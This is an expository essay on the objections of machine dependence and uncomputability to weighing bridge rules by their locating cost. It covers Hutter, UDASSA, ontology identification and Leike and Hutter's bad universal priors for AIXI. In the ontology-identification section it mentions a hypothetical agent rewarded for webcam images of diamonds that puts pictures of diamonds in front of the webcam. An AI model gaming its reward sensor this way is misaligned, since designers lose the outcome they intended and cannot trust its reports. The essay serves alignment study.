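# Machine dependence and uncomputability as objections to weighing bridge rules by the cost of locating things

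## Bridge rules and the cost in bits of finding something in a world model

A bridge rule links a world model to something outside the model's vocabulary. A world model is a program or theory that generates a description of a world and how it changes, for example the laws of motion and the starting position of every particle. Such a description mentions particles but not camera images or diamonds, at least not by name. A reasoner who wants to predict the next camera image needs a rule for reading images off the particles, and one who wants more diamonds needs a rule for picking out the particles that make up a diamond.

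The choice of bridge rules matters in the theory of induction, in philosophical work on an observer's place in a very large universe, and in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), where an agent may learn a model of the world that no human wrote. One proposal is to count the bits needed to state each candidate rule to someone who already has the world model, and to prefer the rule that needs the fewest. Critics object that the count depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language and that no algorithm can compute it.

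People seldom notice the bridge in everyday science because they supply it themselves. An astronomer who has calculated the position of Mars also knows where the telescope stands and where it points. The lecture slides *Information-theoretic idealism* (2024) describe the standard method as two steps: physics predicts how the world evolves, and the reasoner then locates himself or herself inside it. From the first step alone, no one can predict what he or she will see. For example, suppose a universe contains two observers, one about to see red and the other blue. A reasoner who has a complete record of that universe, but does not know which observer he or she is, cannot say which colour comes next.

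### Cai and the coloured tiles

Cai is an imaginary agent that experiences only a stream of three colours: cyan, magenta and yellow. So far Cai has seen CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY, and it has to predict the next four letters. Cai starts by assuming that its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change state step by step under fixed local laws. The grid is three tiles by three, each tile is white, black or gray, and Cai is the black tile in the middle. Diagonal neighbours do not affect each other, so only the tiles below, to the left, above and to the right can affect Cai. It takes each group of four colours as a reading of those four tiles, in that order.

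Hypothesis A has a simple bridge in which cyan stands for black, yellow for white and magenta for gray. Under this bridge, the tile below Cai is always black, the tile on the left is always white, the tile above turns black once, at the third step, and the tile on the right alternates between gray and white. This pattern requires rather complicated laws. Hypothesis B has a more complicated bridge from tiles to colours but much simpler laws. Both fit all sixteen colours so far, but they imply different grid states and different future colours.

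Any rule for choosing between A and B has to penalize complexity in both the world model and the bridge. If the bridge's complexity weren't counted, Cai could conclude that the universe is a single apricot and link each of its atoms to its own elaborate experience. If only the bridge's complexity were counted, Cai would favor a world full of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations, because the bridge could then be very simple. Designers could avoid the choice by writing one fixed bridge into the agent as an axiom, but the agent could then never correct a mistake in it, even after a change of hardware.

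### Measuring descriptions in bits

The method for counting the bits needed to find something in a world model comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies the lengths of descriptions. A universal machine is a computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program. A Python or C interpreter is a universal machine if we ignore memory limits. A program is a finite string of bits that the machine runs, such as an encoded instruction to print "01" half a million times. The reference machine is whichever universal machine we choose for measuring lengths.

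The description length of a string x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x and stop. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a small K, since a short program can print them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a K close to a million, since hardly any such sequence has a description much shorter than itself. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but their K is small because a short program can compute them.

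Conditional description length, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine is given y as input. If y is a record of a million coin tosses and x is the same record backwards, K(x) is about a million bits, while K(x | y) is only the length of an instruction to reverse the input. If y is a book of 1,024 pages and x is one of those pages, a program needs only ten bits for the page number and a short instruction to copy that page, however much text it holds. The locating cost of a bridge rule is its description length given the world model, and it can likewise be tiny compared with the size of the thing it locates. The cost gap between two rival bridge rules is the difference between their locating costs on the same machine.

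A universal prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and usually more to those with shorter programs. If the reference machine reads its program from coin tosses, the chance that the tosses spell out a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n). Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, defines the prior m(x) as the sum of these chances over all programs that output x and stop. A variant, M(x), sums the chances of all programs whose output begins with x, which makes it suitable for prediction. After 011011011011011, for instance, 0 is the more probable next bit under M, because a program that keeps repeating 011 is shorter than one that repeats it five times and then does something else. In the conditional form m(x | y), every program can also read y.

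Since short programs contribute most to the sum, m(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). Converting lengths to weights in the same way gives the locating-cost prior, which weights a bridge b for a world model w in proportion to 2^(−K(b | w)). Each extra bit halves the weight, so if one bridge takes 40 bits and another takes 52, the odds are 4,096 to 1 in favor of the first.

### World program and observer program

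In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the AI theorist Hutter (2010) made this kind of counting a criterion for choosing between theories of the universe. A program q runs on a universal machine and outputs a string u, the full history of a universe. Hutter suggests picturing u as the data file of a high-resolution 3D film from the big bang to the big crunch. A second program s reads u and outputs a string o, the observations of one observer inside that universe. To avoid the puzzles of human perception, Hutter uses a video camera as the observer. The program s specifies the camera's position, its orientation and the range of what it can register.

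In symbols, UTM(q) = u and UTM(s, u) = o, where UTM is the universal machine. Among all pairs (q, s) whose output matches the observer's record so far bit for bit, Hutter selects the pair with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). To forecast, one runs this pair past the end of the record and reads the output that follows. Because s takes u as an input, its length doesn't include the bits needed to specify u, so it is a locating cost in the sense defined above.

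Counting only Length(q) would rank a program of a few lines above every theory in physics. The program writes the natural numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and joins them into one endless string, 11011100101… This string contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe at any finite resolution. Hutter calls it the All-a-Carte universe and considers it "rather a theory of nothing than a theory of everything". An observer's record so far appears in it infinitely often, followed each time by a different future, so it supports no forecast without a location. The record of our universe, read as a binary number, is its own place in the list. A program that finds the record by its place must therefore contain the whole record, so counting s as well makes this theory one of the longest.

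Hutter finds a milder version of the problem in the multiverse that runs every possible program. That multiverse also has a short generator, but to find one universe in it, the observer program must specify the program q that generates that universe. The generator and observer program together are then a constant number of bits longer than q and its own observer program.

The same sum decides between the geocentric and heliocentric models when the data are the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model describes the sky more or less as people on Earth see it, so its s is simple, whereas the heliocentric model needs a coordinate transformation in s. If both fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric model would win exactly when it saved more bits in q than it added in s. Cai's choice between A and B involves the same trade-off. Hutter expects the larger universes of modern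 cosmology to do well on this test because he roughly estimates that finding a star or a person in them takes only some tens of bits.

Actual theories do not reproduce the record perfectly, so Hutter adds a term for their errors. For a probabilistic theory Q with a probabilistic observer S, the total is Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log₂ P(o)|, where P(o) is the probability that the pair assigns to the actual observations. Each surprising observation adds bits, so the total for a short but bad bridge rule keeps growing as the record grows.

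Hutter also gives a counting argument for preferring short programs. Suppose that we are equally likely to live in the universe of any program up to some very large length L. A program of length l behaves the same if one appends bits that it never reads, so about 2^(L−l) of these programs generate its universe, and shortening the program by one bit doubles that number. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument assumes that our universe is a random draw from a list of programs. This is a large assumption, and Hutter includes it among the premises.

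Some years earlier, other writers had used the same measure to give weights to observers. The wiki page *UDASSA* traces the idea to posts by Wei Dai on the everything-list, a mailing list devoted to the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. The name is short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", which means that one should treat one's present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with probabilities given by the universal prior. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, added the bits needed to locate an observer, arguing that observers like us get most of their weight from programs with one part that creates a universe and another that selects the observer from it. Paul Christiano arrived at the idea independently in 2011, in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, where the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity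 of specifying it. The scheme works well for infinite universes, because remote observers need longer addresses and the total weight stays finite. It also implies that one person can have many times the weight of another merely by being easier to find. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, called the scheme flawed but a stepping stone to something more general.

Leuenberger later wrote the weight of a brain state as roughly proportional to the prior weight of the universe's history times the conditional weight of the brain state given that history. The second factor is a locating-cost prior. Nobody has shown that the shortest program for an observer must split cleanly in this way, and Finney offered the split only as a strong suspicion. A clever program might, for example, reuse the bits that encode the laws of physics as a coordinate.

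### Observation bridges and value bridges

Hutter's program s is an observation bridge, meaning that it specifies what data an observer in the modelled world receives. Wrong predictions can reveal errors in it. A value bridge specifies which structures in the modelled world count as the things an agent values, and observations may never test whether it is correct.

*Ontology identification*, an article from the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates the difference with an agent whose task is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The article starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which maximises expected reward under a universal prior over computable environments. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict its sense data. If the data come from a webcam, the designers know that a program's output is a forecast of webcam bits. The program may also contain a model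 of the room down to the last atom, but there is no general rule for finding that model or for working out from it how much diamond there is. Rewarding the agent for webcam images of diamonds does not help, because it can put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

The article then specifies the agent's observation bridge in advance. Every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms, with a known function from the simulated light at the webcam to the webcam's data, and the designers define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. But our universe has no fundamental atoms. The agent settles on the simplest atomic universe that fits the results of quantum experiments. That universe contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the imaginary world around that computer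 and places no value on the carbon in front of it, though it may predict its webcam data perfectly well.

A sensible agent would instead decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus electrons, and carry on. It would still have to decide whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same kinds of chemical bond. No experiment could distinguish a value bridge that counts carbon-14 towards diamond from one that leaves it out.

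Value translation means restating a utility function written for one world model in the terms of another. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed an early method for small models with finitely many states, which relies on predictions as much as it can. It looks for a map φ that sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by that distribution. A second map runs in the other direction, and an optimiser adjusts both maps until each model, interpreted through them, imitates the other's transitions and sensor readings as closely as possible. The method measures misfit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

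De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The search, started from random values, found several local optima. In the best of ten runs, the two ends map to the two old ends, the second and fourth cells map to the old second and third, and the middle cell splits almost evenly, with probability 0.503 on the old second cell and 0.496 on the old third. The split does no harm here because only the right-hand end has value. If the agent had valued the old third cell instead, it would now value the fourth cell fully and the middle cell at about a half, only because the search stopped at that optimum.

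Exact ties are also possible. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines an ontology as a function that gives each possible history of the world a list of feature strengths. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ that turns the new ontology's list for each history into the old ontology's list for that history. This condition determines Ψ only on the lists that histories produce and on their linear combinations. Suppose that in all the histories under consideration the feature "diamond in the vault" is exactly as strong as the feature "diamond on the vault's camera". Then a Ψ that relies on the first feature and a Ψ that relies on the second both qualify. They give different results only in a history where someone tampers with the camera.

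Among value bridges that fit equally well, the locating-cost prior favours the one that takes the fewest bits to state in terms of the new model. "Six protons" is a shorter definition of carbon than "six protons and six neutrons", and if the extra condition adds 10 bits, the prior favours the broader definition by 1,024 to 1. The shorter rule may not be the one the designers meant. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* worried that a strong demand for simplicity could exclude the intended translator in a diamond problem, because that translator may have to interpret a very large and sophisticated predictor. Hutter's third term also lets accumulated prediction errors outweigh a bad initial ranking of observation bridges, but value bridges have no such safeguard.

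### The two objections

Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, raised both objections five days after posting the summary of UDASSA.

The first objection, machine dependence, is that description lengths vary with the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem limits the difference between two machines to a translation constant, the number of bits one machine needs to simulate the other. Even so, the two machines can rank the same two candidates in opposite orders. Finney knew of nothing in computability theory that makes one machine the right choice.

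The second objection is that K is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm finds K(x) for every x. It is only limit-computable, which means that some procedure eventually reaches the right value by revising its guesses but doesn't indicate when it has made its last revision. More computation improves the approximation, but Finney knew of no bound on the remaining error.

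## The case that the choice of machine does not matter

One reply to the machine-dependence objection accepts that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary but denies that it makes a lasting difference. Solomonoff (1964) discussed how far the results depend on the exact machine in the paper that introduced the universal prior, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. According to *Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, he later distinguished the sense in which the prior on one machine is universal from the question of how much the prior changes with the machine.

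Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe on one big computer. He addresses the choice of computer in one sentence: "The choice of the Turing machine is not important." A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. Hutter fixes a universal machine before comparing theories of the universe and says its details do not matter, since "drawn conclusions are typically independent of them".

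### The interpreter argument

These remarks rest on the invariance theorem, which has a short proof. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can carry out any computation, it can run an interpreter for V. This interpreter is a fixed string c such that U, given c followed by any program p, does exactly what V does given p alone. A Python interpreter written in C is a familiar example.

Now take any string x, and let p be the shortest program that makes V output x, so that p is K_V(x) bits long. The string c followed by p makes U output x. It may not be the shortest U program for x, but the shortest one cannot be longer than this, so

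K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |c|,

where |c| is the length of the interpreter. The programmer wrote c before anyone chose x, so |c| does not depend on x. An interpreter d for the opposite direction gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |d|. The two description lengths of x therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter, whatever x is.

The proof also works for locating costs. The interpreter only has to pass the world model w to the simulated machine, so K_U(b | w) ≤ K_V(b | w) + |c| for every bridge rule b. Changing machines may lengthen one bridge rule's description and shorten another's, so the gap between their locating costs can change by up to |c| + |d|. If the interpreters are 300 and 200 bits long, a gap of 600 bits on V is still at least 100 bits on U and favours the same bridge rule, but a gap of 40 bits on V may be reversed on U.

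Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if we first choose two machines and then study longer and longer stretches of a sequence, their description lengths per symbol converge, because the total lengths differ by at most a constant. But if we start from one particular sequence and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything". The second case is the relevant one for a locating cost, because a bridge rule is one particular object, and often a short one.

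Some of Hutter's conclusions hold even though description lengths depend on the machine. The All-a-Carte theory scores worse than ordinary physics by roughly the length of a record of the whole universe, and any interpreter between two ordinary programming languages is far shorter than that.

### From description lengths to predictions

The stronger part of the case concerns predictions. Each program p that counts towards the universal prior M_V(x) has a counterpart on U, namely c followed by p, whose weight is smaller by the factor 2^(−|c|). Adding up the counterparts gives

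M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−|c|) · M_V(x) for every x.

Mathematicians say that M_U dominates M_V. By the same argument, with d in place of c, M_V dominates M_U. Schmidhuber describes the constant factor as the probability of guessing a compiler, or the chance that coin tosses produce the interpreter. For a 20-bit interpreter, this chance is about one in a million.

Dominance can be proved without thinking in terms of programs. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* derives it from a weighted average over a list of all the distributions of some suitable kind. The n-th distribution gets the weight 1/(n(n+1)), and these weights sum to 1. No term in the average is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term. The average therefore gives every string at least 1/10,100 of the probability that the hundredth distribution gives it.

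Suppose a forecaster incurs a loss of −log₂ q bits whenever something happens to which the forecaster had given probability q. The loss is one bit if q is 1/2 and three bits if q is 1/8. The losses over a whole sequence x add up to −log₂ M(x), so dominance implies that the total loss from using M_U is never more than |c| bits above the total loss from using M_V. Sterkenburg proves the general form of this result, in which the total loss of a forecaster who averages a pool of predictors never exceeds that of the i-th predictor by more than −log w(i), where w(i) is that predictor's starting weight. The bound holds for every sequence and at every length, with no assumption about how the world produces the data.

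A bound on prediction errors follows if the data form a computable sequence. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Then M gives every initial stretch of it a probability of at least 2^(−K). That probability is the product of the probabilities that M gave to the successive bits, so the sum of their negative natural logarithms is at most K ln 2. Since 1 − q is never larger than −ln q, we have

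Σ (1 − M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)) ≤ K ln 2,

where the sum runs over the entire infinite sequence. For a program of 1,000 bits, the amounts by which M falls short of certainty in the correct bit add up to at most 693. A sum of infinitely many such amounts can be finite only if they tend to zero, so M learns the sequence. Changing to a machine with a translation constant of 300 bits adds at most 208 to the bound.

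Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, report a more general bound, which Solomonoff proved in 1978, for data drawn at random from any computable distribution μ. The expected sum of the squared differences between M's probabilities and those of μ is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. They also give a bound on future errors, which can fall quickly once data arrive. In one example, an image with a complexity of about a million bits repeats forever. Before the first copy, the bound on errors is on the order of a million. After one copy, a program that has the image as input needs only an instruction to repeat it, so the bound on the remaining errors is tiny.

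Two reasoners who start with different machines also come to agree with each other. The relevant theorem is due to Blackwell and Dubins (1962), and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets it out for universal priors. Let P and Q be probability distributions over infinite sequences, neither of which rules out any finite beginning, and suppose that Q gives positive probability to every event to which P does. Let both update on the same first n observations. As n grows, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event tends to zero, P-almost surely. The events include statements about the whole infinite future, such as "there will be infinitely many 1s". Two universal priors satisfy the condition in both directions because each dominates the other. (They first need rescaling, since programs that stop printing leave their totals below 1.)

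"P-almost surely" means that the convergence may fail on some sequences, provided that P gives the set of them probability zero. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. The bound on the forecasters' charges allows this, because the first forecaster can repeatedly fall a little behind the second and catch up, without ever being more than |c| bits behind in total. Neth regards the qualification as a normal feature of Bayesian convergence theorems. It matters little if some computable distribution generates the data, because each universal prior then merges with that distribution, and so with the other prior, with probability 1. The guarantee covers only the uncomputable priors themselves, and Neth shows that computable approximations to them need not merge.

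In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) builds this kind of agreement into a theory of physics. The theory starts from an observer's present state, coded as a string of bits, and uses universal induction to derive the chances of what the observer sees next. Müller compares the choice of code with the choice of coordinates in general relativity. The theory uses a countable set of distributions that agree in the limit, instead of a single prior. This is perhaps the most principled form of the view that the machine doesn't matter, since nobody has to pick a machine. But when distributions in the set still differ on a probability, the theory assigns it no single value.

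### Errors that are finite but too large

A finite error can still be large enough to spoil every prediction a person ever makes. The merging theorem doesn't limit how long merging takes, so two priors can disagree for a trillion observations and still satisfy it. There is also no largest translation constant among universal machines, because a designer can always build a more awkward one. Rathmanner and Hutter accept the point for short sequences. They write that for any short x and any finite continuation y, one can choose a universal machine whose prior predicts that y comes next.

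The usual reply is that everyone has a lot of data. A person who takes in ten million bits a second for thirty years receives about 10^16 bits, and a million-bit interpreter is one ten-billionth of that length. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and suggest putting background knowledge, up to the whole of science, in front of the sequence to be predicted, so that the combined sequence is long even if the new data are only a few readings. Defenders can add that any Bayesian has to start from some prior, possibly a bad one, so this risk is not peculiar to priors built on universal machines.

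This reply works well for someone who predicts sensory data and starts from a machine much like an ordinary programming language. It does not help with a machine whose constant exceeds 10^16 bits, and it assumes that the constants people actually face are far smaller. It also counts raw bits, but data correct a prior only when rival hypotheses give them different probabilities. A day of static from an untuned radio contains many bits, but it provides no evidence for one theory over another if both predict static.

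### Bridges that make the same predictions

If two bridges a and b share a world model w, the locating-cost prior on machine U sets the odds of a against b at 2^(K_U(b | w) − K_U(a | w)). By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies these odds by the probability that a gives it, given the earlier observations, divided by the probability that b gives it. If a and b always give the observations equal probabilities, this ratio is always 1, so the odds stay at their prior value however many observations are made.

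For example, suppose that a takes 30 bits on U and b takes 34. The odds are then 16 to 1 in favour of a, so a has a probability of 94%. On V, a takes 36 bits and b takes 32, so the odds are 16 to 1 against a, and its probability is 6%. Two reasoners, one using U and the other V, watch the same sensor, which reads 0 or 1.

In the first case, the bridges make different predictions. Bridge a predicts every reading with certainty and is always right, while b gives each reading a probability of one half, so each reading doubles the odds in favour of a. After fourteen readings, the reasoner using U has odds of 262,144 to 1 and the reasoner using V has odds of 1,024 to 1. The disagreement fades only because both probabilities approach 1, and both are now above 99.9%. The first reasoner's odds are still 256 times the second's, as they were at the start, because each reading multiplies both by the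 same factor.

Now suppose each reading is as probable under a as under b. However many readings there are, one reasoner's probability for a stays at 94% and the other's at 6%.

This doesn't contradict the merging theorem, which covers only events definable in terms of the observations. In the second case, the two reasoners give the same probability to every future reading from the start. They disagree about which bridge is correct, and no sequence of readings can settle that.

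Schmidhuber does the same calculation for universes. Suppose several universes contain a particular observer, and I know only that I am that observer. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that I live in any one of them is proportional to its prior probability. Later observations can distinguish between universes where the observer would see different things. But among universes where the observer would always see the same things, the relative probabilities depend only on the prior, so the constant factor between two machines' priors continues to affect them however many observations I make.

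Hutter's own use of program length raises a similar difficulty. He recommends it as an objective way to decide between theories that so far make the same predictions, such as string theory and the standard model of particle physics combined with gravity. He guesses that a program for the standard model with gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, and that string theory would need about the same, because one must add assumptions about how its extra dimensions curl up. If the two lengths are that close, the choice of machine could decide which theory is simpler. An experiment that separated the theories would make the choice of machine unimportant again, but until then the decision depends on program length alone.

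The washing-out argument therefore covers observation bridges that differ in their predictions. Cai's hypotheses A and B imply different future colours, so a long enough stream of tiles would decide between them on any machine, though this may take a long time. Hutter observes that for every model one can construct another that behaves identically in the past and differs from it at some later date. Until that date, the odds between the two stay at their prior value. A few observation bridges never differ in their predictions. If two cameras in the modelled universe record the same film for ever, one can't tell from the film which of them is the source of one's data. This is harmless for someone who only wants to predict what comes next in the film.

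The choice of machine does matter for value bridges, most of which make no predictions of their own. The agent that wants diamond, for example, has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. Suppose that the broad definition of carbon is four bits shorter on U, while V has a built-in list of atomic varieties that makes the narrow definition, which excludes carbon-14, four bits shorter. The agent can make either 100 kilograms of carbon-14 diamond or 50 kilograms of ordinary diamond, which counts under both definitions. If it weights the definitions by the locating-cost prior on U, the carbon-14 diamond is worth 100 × 16/17, or about 94 kilograms of ordinary diamond, so the agent makes the carbon-14 diamond. On V the carbon-14 diamond is worth only about 6 kilograms, so the agent makes the ordinary kind, even if both versions of the agent know chemistry perfectly.

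Some value bridges can have observable consequences through people. If the agent assumes that its designers label samples by the correct definition, a carbon-14 crystal labelled "diamond" is evidence for the broad definition. Labels would not break the earlier tie between the vault and its camera, though. The assumption that the labels follow the designers' values is also another bridge, which may be as hard to test as the first.

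Adding background knowledge doesn't remove machine dependence in the remaining cases. With a chemistry textbook y as extra input, either machine can copy a definition from it, and both locating costs may fall. But the constants in the invariance theorem for K(b | w, y) are the same however long y is, and the textbook may well contain both definitions. For value bridges that no observation can separate, the invariance theorem is the only part of the case that still applies. A gap of more than |c| + |d| bits between locating costs favours the same bridge on both machines without any data, but a four-bit gap is guaranteed to do so only if the two interpreters total fewer than four bits.

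## The case that a badly chosen machine ruins the result

Changing the machine can harm an agent that acts on its predictions far more than it harms a forecaster. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. On some universal machines, AIXI gets almost none of the reward available to it, even though the same machines are adequate for prediction. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

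In each cycle, AIXI chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, and an environment gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected average reward, usually with later rewards counting for less, so values also lie between 0 and 1. The universal mixture, ξ, is the average of all AIXI's environments, weighted by its universal prior, and AIXI picks the action with the highest value under ξ. These environments include all the computable ones and some that programs can only approximate from below, such as ξ itself.

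### Mixing in an extra environment

The bad priors exist because universality is a weak requirement. Leike and Hutter's mixing lemma covers a universal mixture ξ, any single environment ρ from AIXI's class, and two rational numbers q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 whose sum is at most 1. Under these conditions, ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture, because an environment with weight w in ξ has weight at least qw in ξ′, and qw is positive whenever w is.

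A prior can therefore put 0.999 on one environment, divide the remaining 0.001 among all the others, and still count as universal. This is a minor handicap for a forecaster. The new mixture gives every sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that ξ gives it, so the forecaster's total loss rises by at most ten bits. How much the change harms an agent depends on the favoured environment.

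### The indifference prior

One bad machine makes AIXI indifferent between all its policies. Suppose AIXI has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps, after which no reward counts. An ordinary machine U takes a program and the agent's actions, and outputs observations and rewards. The rigged machine U′ treats the first m bits of its program as a mask and runs the rest on U. At each step where the mask has a 1, U′ flips the agent's action before passing it to U.

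The universal prior generates programs by tossing coins, so every mask is equally likely. Whatever the agent does, the actions that reach U therefore have the same distribution as m fair coin tosses. For example, if action 1 always earns a reward on U and action 0 never does, the agent can expect half the maximum reward from any policy. Every policy has the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how its designers break ties.

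U′ is universal because any program for U works on U′ with m zeros in front, but Leike and Hutter consider it unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. It is also built for one lifetime, so the theorem no longer holds if the agent lives longer and the machine stays the same. They point out that prediction has a similar weakness, because if every program is longer than m bits, the bound on a forecaster's errors allows an error on each of the first m symbols.

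### The dogmatic prior

The other construction also works for agents with unlimited lifetimes, and it can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Let π be any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever", and let ε be a small positive number. Leike and Hutter prove that there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and π's future value under ξ is above ε. They call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

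The proof begins with an environment ν. While the agent follows π, ν gives exactly the same probabilities as ξ. From the agent's first departure from π, ν gives reward 0 for ever, which the authors call going to hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

which is universal by the mixing lemma. With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.005 for ξ. They add up to 0.505 instead of 1, but only their ratio of 100 to 1 affects the agent's choices.

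Suppose the agent has followed π up to the present. Since ν and ξ gave every observation so far the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio at 100 to 1. The agent is 99.01% confident in ν and 0.99% confident in ξ, however many steps it has taken. If it continues with π, its value is the same in both environments and is above 0.01 by assumption. If it departs from π, its value is 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. The expected value of departing is therefore at most about 0.0099 × 1, which is less than 0.01, so the agent stays with π.

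For example, suppose the left lever gives an average reward of 0.02 per pull and the right lever gives 0.9. Even if ξ estimates the right lever's reward correctly, AIXI values switching at only 0.0099 × 0.9, or about 0.009, which is less than the 0.02 it expects from staying. It therefore keeps pulling the left lever and gets one forty-fifth of the reward it could. Any reward from the right lever would refute ν, but AIXI never pulls it. It would consider switching only if its expected reward from the left lever fell to about 0.01.

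The same construction can make AIXI do badly on some easy tasks. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns a third of the maximum, and a suitable dogmatic prior keeps AIXI on that policy, even though random guessing would earn half. The prior doesn't have this effect if AIXI considers only the next reward, because hell affects only later rewards.

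### AIXI's claims to optimality

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy π about as closely as one likes. Later rewards count for less, so there is some k for which only the first k steps matter much. For example, if each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the rewards after the first 459 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight. There are finitely many histories of k steps, so one can choose ε below the value of π in all of them. AIXI then follows π throughout these steps, so its value is close to π's in every environment.

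This undermines a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy π is the sum

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

over all environments ν, where w(ν) is the universal prior's weight and V(π, ν) is the policy's value in that environment. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, provided that the score and the agent use the same machine. But some computable policy scores as close to the minimum as one likes, since a lookup table can store the first k actions of the worst policy. Give AIXI a dogmatic prior for that table, and its score on the original machine also falls nearly to the minimum.

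A similar result follows from keeping AIXI fixed and changing the machine that defines the score. If that machine puts almost all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action brings reward 0 forever and any other first action brings reward 1 forever, AIXI scores close to 0, while the best policies score close to 1. Conversely, Leike and Hutter show that any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores within ε of the maximum under some universal mixture.

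One optimality result for AIXI doesn't depend on the machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property for every universal prior. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy has it, if the environments include all the computable ones. If another policy did better than a policy π in some environment, the two would have to choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that produces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent chooses π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse than π there, so π is Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality therefore can't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

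"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of machine. That is a strong conclusion, given that the paper's theorems show only that bad machines exist. They don't give the probability that a designer who picked a machine for other reasons would end up with a bad one.

### How close the bad machines are to ordinary ones

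A natural response is to ban machines that need long interpreters. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on how many extra bits each rigged machine U′ needs to run the ordinary machine U, and on how many U needs to run U′. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the same kind of bounds for a third machine, the one behind what he calls the Gödel prior.

| Prior | Bits to run U′ on U | Bits to run U on U′ |
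|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) + O(1) | 0 |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, PA is Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers), and O(1) is a fixed number of bits.

A limit on interpreter lengths rules out the indifference prior's machine. For an agent that lives a million steps, every program on that machine starts with a million-bit mask, so simulating U on it takes about a million extra bits. Simulating U on the dogmatic machine takes far fewer. With ε = 0.01, −log₂ ε is 6.64, so the table gives 7 bits. (The mixture in the 2015 proof gives ξ a weight of only 0.005, which would require 8 bits. Leike's later version of the proof uses weights of 0.99 and 0.01, which fit the table.) Simulating the dogmatic machine on U also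 takes few extra bits if the policy is simple, and "do nothing" is about as simple as policies get. Any limit that allowed two ordinary programming languages would probably allow the dogmatic machine too.

The dogmatic prior does little harm to prediction, because a forecaster who uses it never has a total loss more than these seven bits above that of a forecaster who uses ξ. The invariance theorem holds with a very small constant, yet the agent still pulls the wrong lever for ever. Imitating π more closely can take more bits, because ε must then be below the value of π even after unlucky histories, but an ε of one in a million takes only 20 bits.

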